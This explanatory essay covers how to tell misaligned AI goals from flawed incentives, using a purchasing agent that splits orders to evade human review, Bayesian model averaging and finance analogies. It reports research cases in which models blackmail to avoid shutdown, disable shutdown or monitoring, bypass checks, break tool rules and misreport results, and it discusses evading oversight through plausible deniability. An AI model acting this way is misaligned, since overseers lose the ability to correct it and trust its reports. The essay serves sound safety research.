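# Weighing false alarms against missed misalignment when baseline models are uncertain

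## The two explanations of a deviation, and why the baseline is in doubt

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out tasks such as placing orders, editing files or sending messages with little supervision. Organisations steer agents with incentives, which include the scores an agent's work receives, the rewards its developer used in training, and the instructions it is given. Sometimes an agent does something that these incentives do not seem to explain. Its goals may differ from what its principals (the people on whose behalf it acts) want, or observers may have misunderstood what the incentives encourage. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the people in charge often have to choose a remedy before they know which explanation is right.

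### What following incentives means

Developers train many agents through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour, uses a home-cleaning robot to illustrate how this can go wrong. Its designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. The reward, however, depends on visible clutter, so the robot can earn more by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables, which it could do without having a purpose of its own.

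An incentive follower is an imagined agent whose only goal is to do what its scores, rewards and instructions make worthwhile. An incentive flaw is a fault in the scores, instructions or environment, such as the clutter reward, that would lead even an incentive follower to behave badly. The definition includes the environment because systems also learn to break constraints that their designers took for granted, as Dharna and colleagues document.

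The flaw can also arise after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines deployed models that exploit faults in a task description. In its data-entry setting, one task is missing, and the model misbehaves by making up an answer instead of leaving the gap or reporting it. The paper adds that such behaviour may still often stem from training rewards. This matters to a firm that buys its agent from a developer, because the firm can read its own scoring rule but usually cannot inspect the rewards that shaped the agent before delivery.

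Goal misalignment means that the agent pursues something its principals do not want, or tolerates harm in pursuing it, and that correcting the incentive alone would not stop the agent. The last condition distinguishes goal misalignment from an incentive flaw. If the designer starts to penalise hidden objects and the robot stops hiding them, an incentive flaw explains the hiding. If the robot keeps looking for ways to make a dirty house pass for a clean one, even when this lowers its reward, its behaviour has another cause.

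### The purchasing agent

In an invented example, a firm lets an AI agent do its purchasing and scores it on price and delivery time. Orders above a certain limit go to human review. Of 100 such orders, the agent splits 14 into smaller ones, each below the limit, and these escape review.

Both explanations fit. Review takes time, the agent loses points for late deliveries, and perhaps nobody told it that splitting an order was forbidden. In that case, an incentive follower would split orders too. Alternatively, the agent may be avoiding human scrutiny for some other reason, or it may value fast delivery so far above everything else that it accepts losing the check. In either case, it would find another way around review if the firm closed this one. The firm can repair the incentive, replace the agent, do both, or test first.

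To call 14 splits strange, the firm needs some idea of how many an incentive follower would have made. A model that predicts this number is a baseline, and a deviation is a difference between what the agent did and what a baseline predicted. The order log records the 14 splits, but someone has to work out the predicted number from assumptions about how long review takes, how much a late delivery lowers the score, and what the agent had learned about splitting before the firm bought it. Depending on the assumptions, the predicted number can be far below 14 or close to it, and if it is close, there is no deviation to explain.

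### The joint hypothesis problem

Financial economists had the same difficulty when they tried to test whether markets are efficient, meaning that prices fully reflect the available information. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, observed that this definition is too general to test. To show that a trading rule earns abnormal returns, a researcher must first define a normal return, which requires a model of how investors price risk. The result then depends on whether the model is valid as well as on whether the market is efficient. Fama told Walker, in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that nobody can say prices reflect all information without taking "a stance on what the price should be".

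The 1970 review contains a case that resembles the purchasing agent's rather closely. The economist Michael Jensen wanted to know whether the managers of 115 mutual funds had special information. He needed a "norm", Fama's term for the return that a manager without such information would have earned at the same risk. Jensen took the norm from a pricing model in which expected return rises with a fund's exposure to movements of the whole market. After charges and fees, 89 of the 115 funds left their investors worse off than the norm over the ten years to 1964. A different theory of risk would have given a different norm, and possibly a different count, from the same returns.

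Fama (1991), in a sequel also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls this the "joint-hypothesis problem". When returns look anomalous, it is ambiguous how much of the anomaly comes from an inefficient market and how much from a bad model. It is easy to rely on a baseline without noticing, as early researchers did. In *My Life in Finance*, Fama recalls that much early work looked for correlation between successive stock returns and assumed that an efficient market would show none. That holds only if the return investors require is constant over time, or at least varies without a pattern of its own, and neither is likely.

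For an agent, the hypothesis under test is that it merely follows its incentives, and the baseline takes the place of the pricing model. The test is of the agent and the baseline together, so a failure does not show which is at fault. Both may be, since a firm can have a bad scoring rule and a misaligned agent at once. Fama also points out that tests of pricing models nearly always assume efficient markets, and a similar problem arises with baselines. If the firm estimates its baseline from the agent's own past orders, it assumes that the agent was following its incentives all along, so any steady misalignment becomes part of the baseline and goes undetected.

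Researchers who investigate AI behaviour make the same point. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the research site Alignment Forum, states that "Behavior underdetermines motivation" and lists ten alarming behaviours for which closer study found a benign explanation. In one of them, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, against explicit instructions. This looked like self-preservation, but the investigators traced it to confusion over which instruction took priority. When they stated that the shutdown instruction did, the behaviour stopped. The post collects cases that support its point, so they show that the ambiguity arises in practice but not how often alarming behaviour turns out to be harmless.

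The same post draws a slightly different distinction, between misalignment, where the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and mistakes, where it did harm without realising. A deviation caused by a mistake reflects an error in the baseline, because an incentive follower of limited ability makes mistakes too. A baseline that assumes a flawless incentive follower will count every mistake as a deviation.

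### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Fama reports that stock returns over three to five years seemed to reverse strongly in data from 1926 to 1985, but that the evidence disappeared when the years up to 1940 were left out. Economists can't rerun the 1930s to find out which sample is misleading, but researchers can often have an agent repeat its task. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, their developer Anthropic re-ran them from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence the models saw, to test whether their actions changed.

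Investigators can also change the incentive, or what the agent has learned about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, start from a version of the joint hypothesis problem. A model that tries to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its output) and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then made both copies choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described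 one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

Researchers can give two copies of a model opposite beliefs, which economists cannot do with a stock market. But Højmark and colleagues note that their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other objective, for instance to avoid modification. This limit bears directly on the two explanations, because the second kind of model can look like an incentive follower as long as the grader is present.

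The other difference works against the investigator. An agent may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas the fund returns of 1955 did not depend on whether Jensen would later study them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internals can be inspected. For each model, a simple classifier reading its internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This does not show that the models behave differently when tested. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that infers what a test is measuring and adjusts its behavior from one that only notices an artificial setting and has no clear way to game it. In one of their experiments, a model behaved almost identically whether or not it had remarked that the situation might be a test.

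Asking the agent for its reasons does not settle the matter either. Anthropic writes that it should have avoided strong claims about what its model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on how to investigate such cases, accepts that investigators have no ground truth about motives and uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence. So the firm in the example is better placed than a financial economist, but it will likely still have to act on a probability.

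### The two mistakes

A false alarm means blaming the agent's goals for behaviour that an incentive flaw explains. In the purchasing case, the firm pays to replace the agent but leaves the scoring rule unchanged. If the new agent responds to the same score, it will soon split orders too.

Missed misalignment is the opposite mistake, in which the firm blames incentives for behaviour that comes from the agent's misaligned goals. The firm stops counting review time against the agent, considers the matter closed, and keeps an agent that will get round the next control. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a starker example, in which a model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but if the deletion was deliberate subversion, the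 model will circumvent the filter.

### Four terms

The prior is the probability of an explanation before considering the evidence. For the firm, it is the probability that this agent had misaligned goals, estimated, for example, from the record of similar agents. If the firm also used the 14 splits to set the prior, it would count them twice. An agent with misaligned goals counts as misaligned even if the scoring rule is also flawed, so the probabilities of "misaligned" and "incentive follower" add up to one.

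The Bayes factor for misalignment is $P(E \mid M)/P(E \mid F)$, the probability of the evidence $E$ if the agent's goals are misaligned ($M$) divided by its probability if the agent is an incentive follower ($F$). A value of 3 means that misaligned agents would produce such evidence three times as often as incentive followers, and a value of 1 means that the evidence does not favor either explanation. The denominator comes from the baseline, so doubt about the baseline makes the Bayes factor uncertain too. The same 14 splits give an enormous factor if they are nearly impossible under the baseline, and a factor around 1 or lower if they are ordinary under it. The numerator requires a prediction of how often a misaligned agent would split orders, which is rarely easier to make.

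The posterior is the probability of an explanation given the evidence. It is easiest to calculate using odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the Bayes factor. For example, suppose the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A Bayes factor of 3 turns these into odds of 3 to 9, a posterior of 25%. With a prior of 1%, the same evidence gives a posterior of only about 3%.

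The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. If $p$ is the posterior probability of misalignment, the expected loss of action $a$ is $p \cdot L(a, M) + (1-p) \cdot L(a, F)$, where $L(a, M)$ is the loss if the agent is misaligned and $L(a, F)$ is the loss if it is an incentive follower. Again only to illustrate the arithmetic, if $p$ is 25% and keeping the agent leads to a loss of 40 units if it is misaligned and nothing otherwise, the expected loss of keeping it is 10 units. Replacing it, at a loss of 8 units in either case, would have a lower expected loss, even though the agent is three times as likely to be an incentive follower as to be misaligned.

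## Listing the possible explanations and building rival baselines

The posterior odds compare a misaligned agent with an incentive follower. But an incentive follower could have split orders for several reasons, each with a different expected number of splits. The firm therefore has to list the explanations it will consider and what each one predicts. It should do this before studying the 14 splits closely, because anyone who already knows the pattern can write an explanation to match it.

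### The list

| Explanation | In the purchasing case | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the written score | It weighs only price and the supplier's delivery time | Splits occur where two suppliers are cheaper or faster than one, however long review takes |
| It also responds to unwritten pressures | Review delays delivery, and late delivery costs points | Splits cluster on urgent orders and become rarer when review gets faster |
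| It misread the task or was confused | It believes, say, that the limit applies to each supplier separately | Splits depend on the wording of the instructions and stop after a clear correction |
| It took the setting for a test or a puzzle | It treats the limit as an obstacle in an exercise | The rate changes with how artificial the orders look |
| Its goals are misaligned | It wants to escape review | Splits continue when review costs nothing, and another way round appears when the firm blocks this one |
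| Both causes operate | Splitting earns points, and the agent also wants to escape review | Correcting the score removes only some of the splits |
| Something nobody listed | Unknown | None of the other predictions fits well |

An agent that only misreads the task, or only mistakes real orders for an exercise, is not misaligned, but one that does both is. An explanation that nobody listed might or might not involve misalignment.

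In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) offer a way to look for explanations missing from the list. They attribute a harmful action to an agent's own values only if the request and its context were benign and the system was working properly. This excludes misuse, such as malicious input or tampering with the agent's training, and malfunction, where the agent lacked the ability or some component failed. For the firm, misuse might be a supplier's message telling the agent to place small orders, and a malfunction might be ordering software that rejects large amounts.

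Passing these checks does not show that the agent's goals are the cause. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent in an overcrowded hospital sends patient records to an outside service because the staff are pressing for speed. They class this as misalignment because nobody asked for anything harmful and nothing was broken. But an incentive flaw could still explain it if the agent would keep the records in-house once speed mattered less.

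### Baselines A and B

Baseline A uses only the written score and ignores review. For each of the 100 orders, the firm compares the score for placing it whole with the score for splitting it. Splitting scores higher for 5 orders, where two suppliers each have the better price on part of the goods. Baseline A therefore predicts that an incentive follower splits 5% of orders above the limit.

Baseline B repeats the comparison but adds the wait for review to the delivery time. Another 7 orders would now arrive late if the agent placed them whole, so baseline B predicts 12%.

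The firm also assumes a 20% rate for an agent that wants to escape review. Such an agent would split the orders where splitting improves its score and some others, but probably not all 100, because a log without a single large order would attract attention. This is the weakest of the three numbers because the firm has no scoring rule to calculate it from. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a competent misaligned model is likely to act where it has plausible deniability. A careful enough agent would keep its rate near 12%, so the count could not expose it.

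The count also varies by chance. If the agent splits each order independently with a probability of 12%, the count will usually be between about 9 and 15, so 14 is unremarkable. Under baseline A, the count will usually be between about 3 and 7, and 14 is far above that range. For the agent that wants to escape review, the count will usually be between 16 and 24, so 14 is somewhat low. The firm does not have to decide which baseline is correct, because it can average over them.

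The baselines also differ in which orders they expect the agent to split. Baseline B adds the 7 orders that review would make late. If most of the 14 split orders have distant delivery dates, baseline B has come close to the right total for the wrong reason, and the firm should trust it less.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the list

The firm's problem is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent pursuing it. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when that behaviour is assumed to be optimal.

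A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that review would make an order three days late, and that splitting the order forfeits a bulk discount worth 2 points to the agent. The agent loses $w$ points for each day of delay and gains $v$ points when no human checks the order. It splits whenever

$$3w + v > 2.$$

An agent splits the order if it cares only about delay ($w = 1$, $v = 0$), only about escaping review ($w = 0$, $v = 3$), or about both ($w = 0.5$, $v = 1$). A reward of zero for everything is also consistent with splitting the order, because every action is then equally good.

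Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This picks out one reward function, but the firm has no particular reason to think it describes the agent's real goals. Watching the agent under different conditions helps more. If review takes no time, the agent splits only when $v > 2$, so an agent that cares only about delay stops splitting, while one that cares only about escaping review continues. An agent with both motives also stops, and it will look innocent until the firm tries an order on which splitting costs less than 1 point.

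All of this assumes that the agent picks the best action for its goals. The problem gets much worse without that assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about how a machine could infer human preferences, but the argument applies to any agent of unknown rationality. They describe the agent as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$, which turns goals into actions and includes any biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

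Three explanations could fit an agent that splits every order that review would delay. It may want punctual deliveries and always choose the best means to that end, or it may want late deliveries and always choose the worst means. If we define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so opposite goals with opposite competence give identical behaviour. The agent may also want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Observing more orders will not show which explanation is right, since all three predict the same behaviour for every order the firm could devise.

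Preferring simple accounts does not eliminate the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. The reversed account is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs, and the fixed rule without a goal is among the simplest accounts. Both results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also claim that a sensible account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the fixed rule, but they support this with qualitative arguments and leave it as a conjecture.

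The firm has to distinguish confusion from misalignment, even though nobody there will suspect the agent of secretly wanting late deliveries. Either could explain why an agent splits orders. It may want to respect review but misunderstand the limit, or it may understand the limit and want to escape review. If the firm explains the rule and the splitting continues, someone can still suppose that the agent misunderstood the explanation.

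To choose between the explanations, the firm needs an assumption that does not come from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. The firm might assume that its agent understands a plain rule about order limits as well as it understands equally complicated rules about payment terms, which would make repeated misreading of the order-limit rule improbable. It might also assume that the agent's goals stay the same from one order to the next. Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes that the agent is roughly rational and errs at random. That assumption is risky here because a confused agent makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a method designed for random errors will treat the repetition as a preference.

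False beliefs can also produce behaviour that looks like goal misalignment. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that chooses the best action for a mistaken picture of the world, and whose actions then produce data that seem to confirm the picture. It argues that changing rewards may not correct such behaviour, because the false belief sustains it. Suppose the purchasing agent believes that review takes a week. It sends few orders to review, so when the firm cuts review to an hour, the agent hardly notices and keeps splitting orders. Before concluding that the agent's goals are misaligned, the firm should make sure that the agent knows about the change.

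### Ten alarming behaviours

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, published in August 2026 by researchers who call their field model forensics, is the most convenient source for checking how often explanations other than misaligned goals turn out to be right. It covers ten cases. In two, the model apparently thought it was facing an attack or an attempt to talk it out of its safety rules. Three, including the shutdown experiments, involved confusion about instructions. In two, the model recognised that the setting was artificial and misbehaved anyway. A leading prompt, poor judgement and excessive zeal in completing the user's task explained the other three.

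Blackmail is probably the best known of the ten. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reported simulations in which models threatened people at fictional companies. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes a version in which the model plays Alex, an AI with access to company email. It learns that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it within seven minutes and that he is having an affair. The chief executive is on a flight, and nobody else can step in.

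Blackmail that looks like self-preservation may be partly a response to the original prompt, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18% when researchers removed that instruction. It also cites a separate study in which sentences of self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

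The instruction accounts for much of the behaviour in that model, but an 18% blackmail rate is still high. Google DeepMind also removed the instruction, along with a sentence that encouraged independence from the user, and Gemini still sent blackmail emails in some runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) attributes the behaviour mostly to training. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment training consisted of chat conversations in which the model did not act as an agent with tools. This is compatible with the effect of the prompt, since a gap in training can leave a model easily influenced and the prompt can then trigger the behaviour.

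*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a study of smaller models, shows how causes can combine. Blackmail required both a conflict of goals and an imminent shutdown, and removing either one ended it. With the conflict but no deadline, Gemma 3 12B considered using the affair as leverage in 90% of its responses but never did so. An investigator who had removed only the deadline would have concluded that the deadline alone caused the blackmail. The firm could make the same mistake if it speeds up review, sees the splits stop and concludes that the agent never wanted to escape review.

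A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, covers 22 models and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have largely removed this behaviour from their latest ones, though its author also considers those models very good at spotting tests. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Opus 4.5 by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. Blackmail rose slightly, while the results of two related tests stayed the same.

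In the Gemini case, models recognize that they are being tested but behave no better as a result. Google DeepMind used a guessing game, the blackmail scenario, and a set of 40 tasks that pressure a model to act unethically. In the guessing game, the model has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the higher-or-lower hints are wrong. It can also cheat by opening the file that contains the number. The prompt forbids cheating. Adding that giving up is fine reduced the cheating somewhat, but it remained frequent.

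A second model then sorted Gemini's written reasoning by how it described the situation. Gemini acted unethically less often than overall when the reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct causal evidence. Still, the pattern makes "it thought this was a test" too vague for the firm's list, because the prediction depends on the kind of test. The researchers also point out that a model that readily treats a situation as a puzzle might do the same in real use.

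In another case, from *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, Singh told Gemini 3 Pro to use only a specified tool for calculations. The model seriously violated this restriction in 16 of the first 20 eligible runs in which the tool returned no number. Across the models tested, the rate ranged from 65% to 100%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts the case as benign because the violations disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

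Singh, however, concludes from the model's written reasoning that it knowingly broke the rule. The clearer instruction does not resolve this disagreement, because a model that was confused by the original rule would obey it, but so would a model that had understood the original rule and broken it because nothing explicit covered the situation.

In the last example, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.5 that it could use a search tool whose results the user would not see, then planted fake results that defamed Anthropic. The model misreported what it had found. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about Anthropic's system card, quotes the company calling this its "most concerning single example of deception-related behavior" from the model's training. Closer study suggested that the model mistook the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an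 AI system reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore such text. Few people would have listed this explanation in advance, which is a good reason to keep an entry for explanations nobody has thought of.

The ten cases were chosen to support the post's point, so they are not a representative sample. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. A collection built around those failures would leave a different impression.

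In the post, "benign" also covers more than incentive flaws. One of the ten is about Claude Mythos Preview, whose drive to finish the task outweighed the risk, so it took aggressive actions that users would not have endorsed. If that drive persisted after the model's developer corrected the incentives, it would be hard not to call it a misaligned goal.

### Whether a harmless story is always available

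A sceptic can object that this method could excuse any behaviour, because someone can always say that the agent was confused, add a sentence to its instructions, and repeat this until the behaviour stops. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives the objection some force, since a planner that fits the behaviour always exists. The model might also supply the excuse itself, by writing that the situation is only a puzzle before doing what it would have done anyway. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely for now. Most safety tests judge a model by its actions, so the excuse would not help it pass, and planting one for researchers who might later read its reasoning would take more long-term planning than current models seem capable of.

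An explanation has to make a prediction that could fail. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives an example with Kimi K2 Thinking, which was supposed to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a file. Existing errors in the library blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors.

If the model was avoiding work, it should do so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it mistakenly believed it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give that advice when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also tested whether the model would hide the shortcut by choosing a narrower review of its work, as it might if it knew its developer would disapprove. They never saw it do so. They conclude that the laziness was real and that they have no substantial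 evidence of misalignment, though the model may have recognised the test or found it confusing.

This reply is weaker than it first appears. The same post advises changing one's mind very little when a prediction fails, because the experiment may have been badly built. That advice is often sensible, but an investigator who always follows it can go on believing any explanation. The post allows an exception when there is good reason to think the test would have detected the effect, for instance because it did so in a case where the answer was already known.

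Anyone who proposes that the agent is misaligned must also name something it would do differently if that were true. Otherwise, "the agent is misaligned but careful" fits almost any record, including a spotless one. If confusion explains why the purchasing agent splits orders, the splitting should stop once the firm states, in words the agent demonstrably understands, that split orders count towards the limit. If the agent still splits 14 orders in 100, the firm should drop the confusion explanation rather than look for an ambiguity in the new sentence.

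## Averaging the evidence over rival baselines

To average over baselines A and B, the firm has to give each a baseline weight, which is the probability that the baseline is the right one if the agent is an incentive follower. Suppose it gives A a weight of 0.8, because the written scoring rule mentions only the supplier's delivery time, and B a weight of 0.2, because the agent may have learned in training to count the days until the goods arrive. The firm should fix these weights before anyone counts the splits, because afterwards the main reason to favor B will be that 12 is close to 14.

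### The formula

Write $F$ for "the agent is an incentive follower", $M$ for "its goals are misaligned", $E$ for the evidence and $w_k$ for the weight of baseline $k$. If exactly one baseline on the list is right, the evidence arises either under A or under B, and the probabilities of these two routes add up:

$$P(E \mid F) = \sum_k w_k \, P(E \mid F, k).$$

This sum is the denominator of the Bayes factor, so the averaged factor for misalignment is

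$$\frac{P(E \mid M)}{\sum_k w_k \, P(E \mid F, k)}.$$

If no baseline on the list is right, the formula still produces a number, and the number can be badly wrong.

### Fourteen splits in 100

If the agent splits each order independently with probability $r$, the probability of exactly 14 splits in 100 orders is

$$\binom{100}{14} r^{14} (1-r)^{86}.$$

This comes to 0.00033 under baseline A ($r = 0.05$), 0.095 under baseline B ($r = 0.12$) and 0.034 for an agent that wants to escape review ($r = 0.20$).

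The binomial coefficient cancels when the firm divides one of these by another. Against baseline A, each split order multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.20/0.05, which is 4, and each order left whole multiplies them by 0.80/0.95, which is about 0.84. Together, the 14 split orders and 86 whole orders give a Bayes factor of about 102. Against baseline B, the same calculation gives 0.35, which mildly favours the incentive follower.

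The averaged denominator is $0.8 \times 0.00033 + 0.2 \times 0.095$, or about 0.019. Dividing 0.034 by this gives a Bayes factor of about 1.7. Suppose the firm starts from a prior of 5% (odds of 1 to 19), perhaps based on the record of similar agents. The posterior probability of misalignment is 84% if the firm uses only baseline A, 1.8% if it uses only baseline B, and 8.4% if it averages.

| Explanation | Predicted rate of splitting | Probability before the count | Probability of exactly 14 splits | Probability after the count |
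|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive follower, baseline A | 5% | 76% | 0.0003 | 1.2% |
| Incentive follower, baseline B | 12% | 19% | 0.095 | 90.4% |
| Misaligned | 20% | 5% | 0.034 | 8.4% |

Averaging the probabilities of the evidence automatically updates the weights on the baselines as well as the assessment of the agent. The count was some 290 times more probable under baseline B than under baseline A, so B's share among the incentive-follower explanations rises from 20% to nearly 99%. Averaging the two posteriors instead gives $0.8 \times 84\% + 0.2 \times 1.8\%$, or about 68%, which is a mistake because it leaves 80% of the weight on baseline A despite the count.

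Even a small weight on baseline B lowers the posterior probability of misalignment substantially. If the firm gives B a weight of 0.02, the averaged Bayes factor is about 15 and the posterior is about 44%, compared with 84% using A alone. A weight of 0.015 already makes misalignment no more likely than not.

The denominator can't be smaller than the contribution from B, so the averaged factor can't exceed the factor against B divided by B's weight. With a weight of 0.02, this ceiling is 0.35/0.02, or about 18, even if 14 splits were impossible under baseline A. Further proof that A fits badly therefore adds almost nothing, and someone who argues from A's poor fit that the agent is misaligned has to show that nothing like B is true.

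### Where the method comes from

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian Model Averaging*, criticise the standard practice of selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data. This leads to overconfidence and to decisions that are riskier than the people making them realise. A firm makes this mistake if it picks baseline A because it is the likelier of the two and then reports 84%.

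*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) gives an example of how much the choice of model can matter when the data barely distinguish the models. It uses records of 441 Irish students to estimate how much better the odds of finishing were at academic secondary schools than at vocational ones, for students of high ability and social class. The data only weakly favored one of two standard formulas for converting a student's background into a chance of finishing, with a Bayes factor of 3.7. But the estimated odds ratio was 23 under one formula and 91 under the other. An analyst who used only the first formula would have reported a 95% interval of 10 to 52, whereas averaging over both formulas gave an interval of 13 to 314.

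Kass and Raftery advise against selecting a single model before making a decision, if the analyst can avoid it. They say selecting one may be reasonable when it has nearly all the posterior probability, or when the models that matter give similar answers. The second condition doesn't hold for the firm, because its baselines disagree about what it wants to know.

Researchers have also tested averaging by setting aside part of a data set and predicting it from the rest. On several data sets, averaging predicted better than any single model, and the gain was larger than the differences among the good single models. A theorem also supports averaging, but it assumes that the list of models and their weights are right, so it guarantees nothing if the list is bad.

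The same article gives a rough scale for reading Bayes factors. A factor between 20 and 150 is strong evidence, while one between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". The Bayes factor for the purchasing agent's record falls from the first range to the second when the firm gives baseline B a weight of one in five.

### Vague predictions

So far each explanation predicts a single rate. The rate for a misaligned agent is the hardest to defend, and a cautious person might instead assume that such an agent is equally likely to split orders at any rate from 0 to 100%. This assumption changes the answer a good deal, even though it is meant only to express ignorance.

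When an explanation allows many rates, the probability of the evidence under it is the average over all of them, each weighted by how probable the explanation makes it. Kass and Raftery stress that the analyst must average rather than pick the rate that fits best. If every rate is equally likely, so is every count from 0 to 100, and 14 splits have a probability of 1/101, or about 0.01, compared with 0.034 under a definite prediction of 20%. The averaged Bayes factor falls from 1.7 to 0.51, and the posterior from 8.4% to 2.6%, because the vague accusation puts most of its probability on counts that did not occur, such as 60 or 90.

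With more data, the effect can look absurd. Suppose the agent splits 1,270 orders out of 10,000, and the firm compares baseline B, at exactly 12%, with the claim that all rates are equally likely. A conventional significance test rejects the baseline, since a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Yet the Bayes factor favours the baseline by about 12 to 1, because the observed 12.7% is much closer to 12% than to most of the rates the rival claim allows. This conflict is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Kass and Raftery discuss the closely related "Bartlett's paradox", in which the more widely an analyst spreads the alternative in an effort to be neutral, the more the Bayes factor favours the definite hypothesis.

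Vagueness about what the incentives predict hurts the agent's defence just as much. If the firm's only baseline were "an incentive follower might split anything from none to all", and misaligned agents still split 20%, the 14 splits would favour misalignment by 3.4 to 1.

The result can depend heavily on which definite numbers the firm chooses. If it had expected a misaligned agent to split 15% of large orders instead of 20%, the averaged posterior would be 23%; if it had expected 25%, the posterior would be 0.8%. Nobody at the firm could give a good reason for choosing among these three rates, so this uncertainty is about as serious as the doubt over the baseline. The firm can handle it the same way, by listing several kinds of misaligned agent, weighting them, and averaging over them in the numerator too.

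Kass and Raftery also recommend recomputing the factor under many assumptions. They describe a study of why people make errors when querying a database. The researchers tried about ten million alternative sets of assumptions. The factor started at 8 and never fell below 3 once they had dropped the unreasonable alternatives, so they concluded that there was some evidence, but not strong evidence. The firm's result is less robust, because the factor crosses 1 within the range of rates a reasonable person might choose. The firm should report the range and be suspicious of anyone who reports only 8.4%.

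### Doubting the benchmark in finance

Investors choosing among mutual funds face a problem similar to the firm's. When a manager's returns beat a benchmark, the manager may be skilled or lucky, or the benchmark may be wrong. Baks, Metrick and Wachter worked out how an investor should reason about skill in *Should Investors Avoid All Actively Managed Mutual Funds* (2001). They start with a prior probability that a manager is skilled, compute a Bayes factor from the manager's returns, and combine the two with the same formula the firm uses for misalignment. In their model, an unskilled manager trails the benchmark by slightly more than the fees and trading costs.

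They applied this to 1,437 American equity funds, with an average of 51 months of returns each. Robert Sanborn of the Oakmark Fund had the best record by the usual statistical test, beating the benchmark by 0.92 percentage points a month. If no manager could beat the benchmark except by luck, at least one of the 1,437 funds would still have a record that good about 18% of the time, so a conventional test can't reject that hypothesis.

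Baks and colleagues nevertheless found that only an extremely sceptical investor should avoid every active manager. Someone who believes that 2 managers in 10,000 have skill, and that 1 in 10,000 can beat the benchmark by a quarter of a percentage point a month, should put money with at least one active manager. Failing to reject a hypothesis is not the same as having good reason to act on it, so the firm could fail to prove misalignment and still have good grounds for a precaution.

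The study helps less with the firm's other difficulty, because Baks and colleagues measure every fund against one benchmark at a time. They acknowledge that "nobody knows the correct model of performance evaluation", and report that two other popular benchmarks lead to the same qualitative conclusions. This tests whether the conclusions are robust to the choice of benchmark, but it doesn't average over the benchmarks. The purchasing agent would fail the same test, since A and B lead to opposite conclusions.

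Pástor and Stambaugh (2000), in *Evaluating and Investing in Equity Mutual Funds*, come closer, because they let the investor state separate priors about managers' skill and about how far the pricing model behind the benchmark may be off. To separate the two, they add passive indexes, which involve no manager's judgement, from outside the benchmark. If the model also misprices those indexes, part of a fund's apparent success probably comes from the model's error. Their performance estimates generally vary less across benchmarks than standard estimates do.

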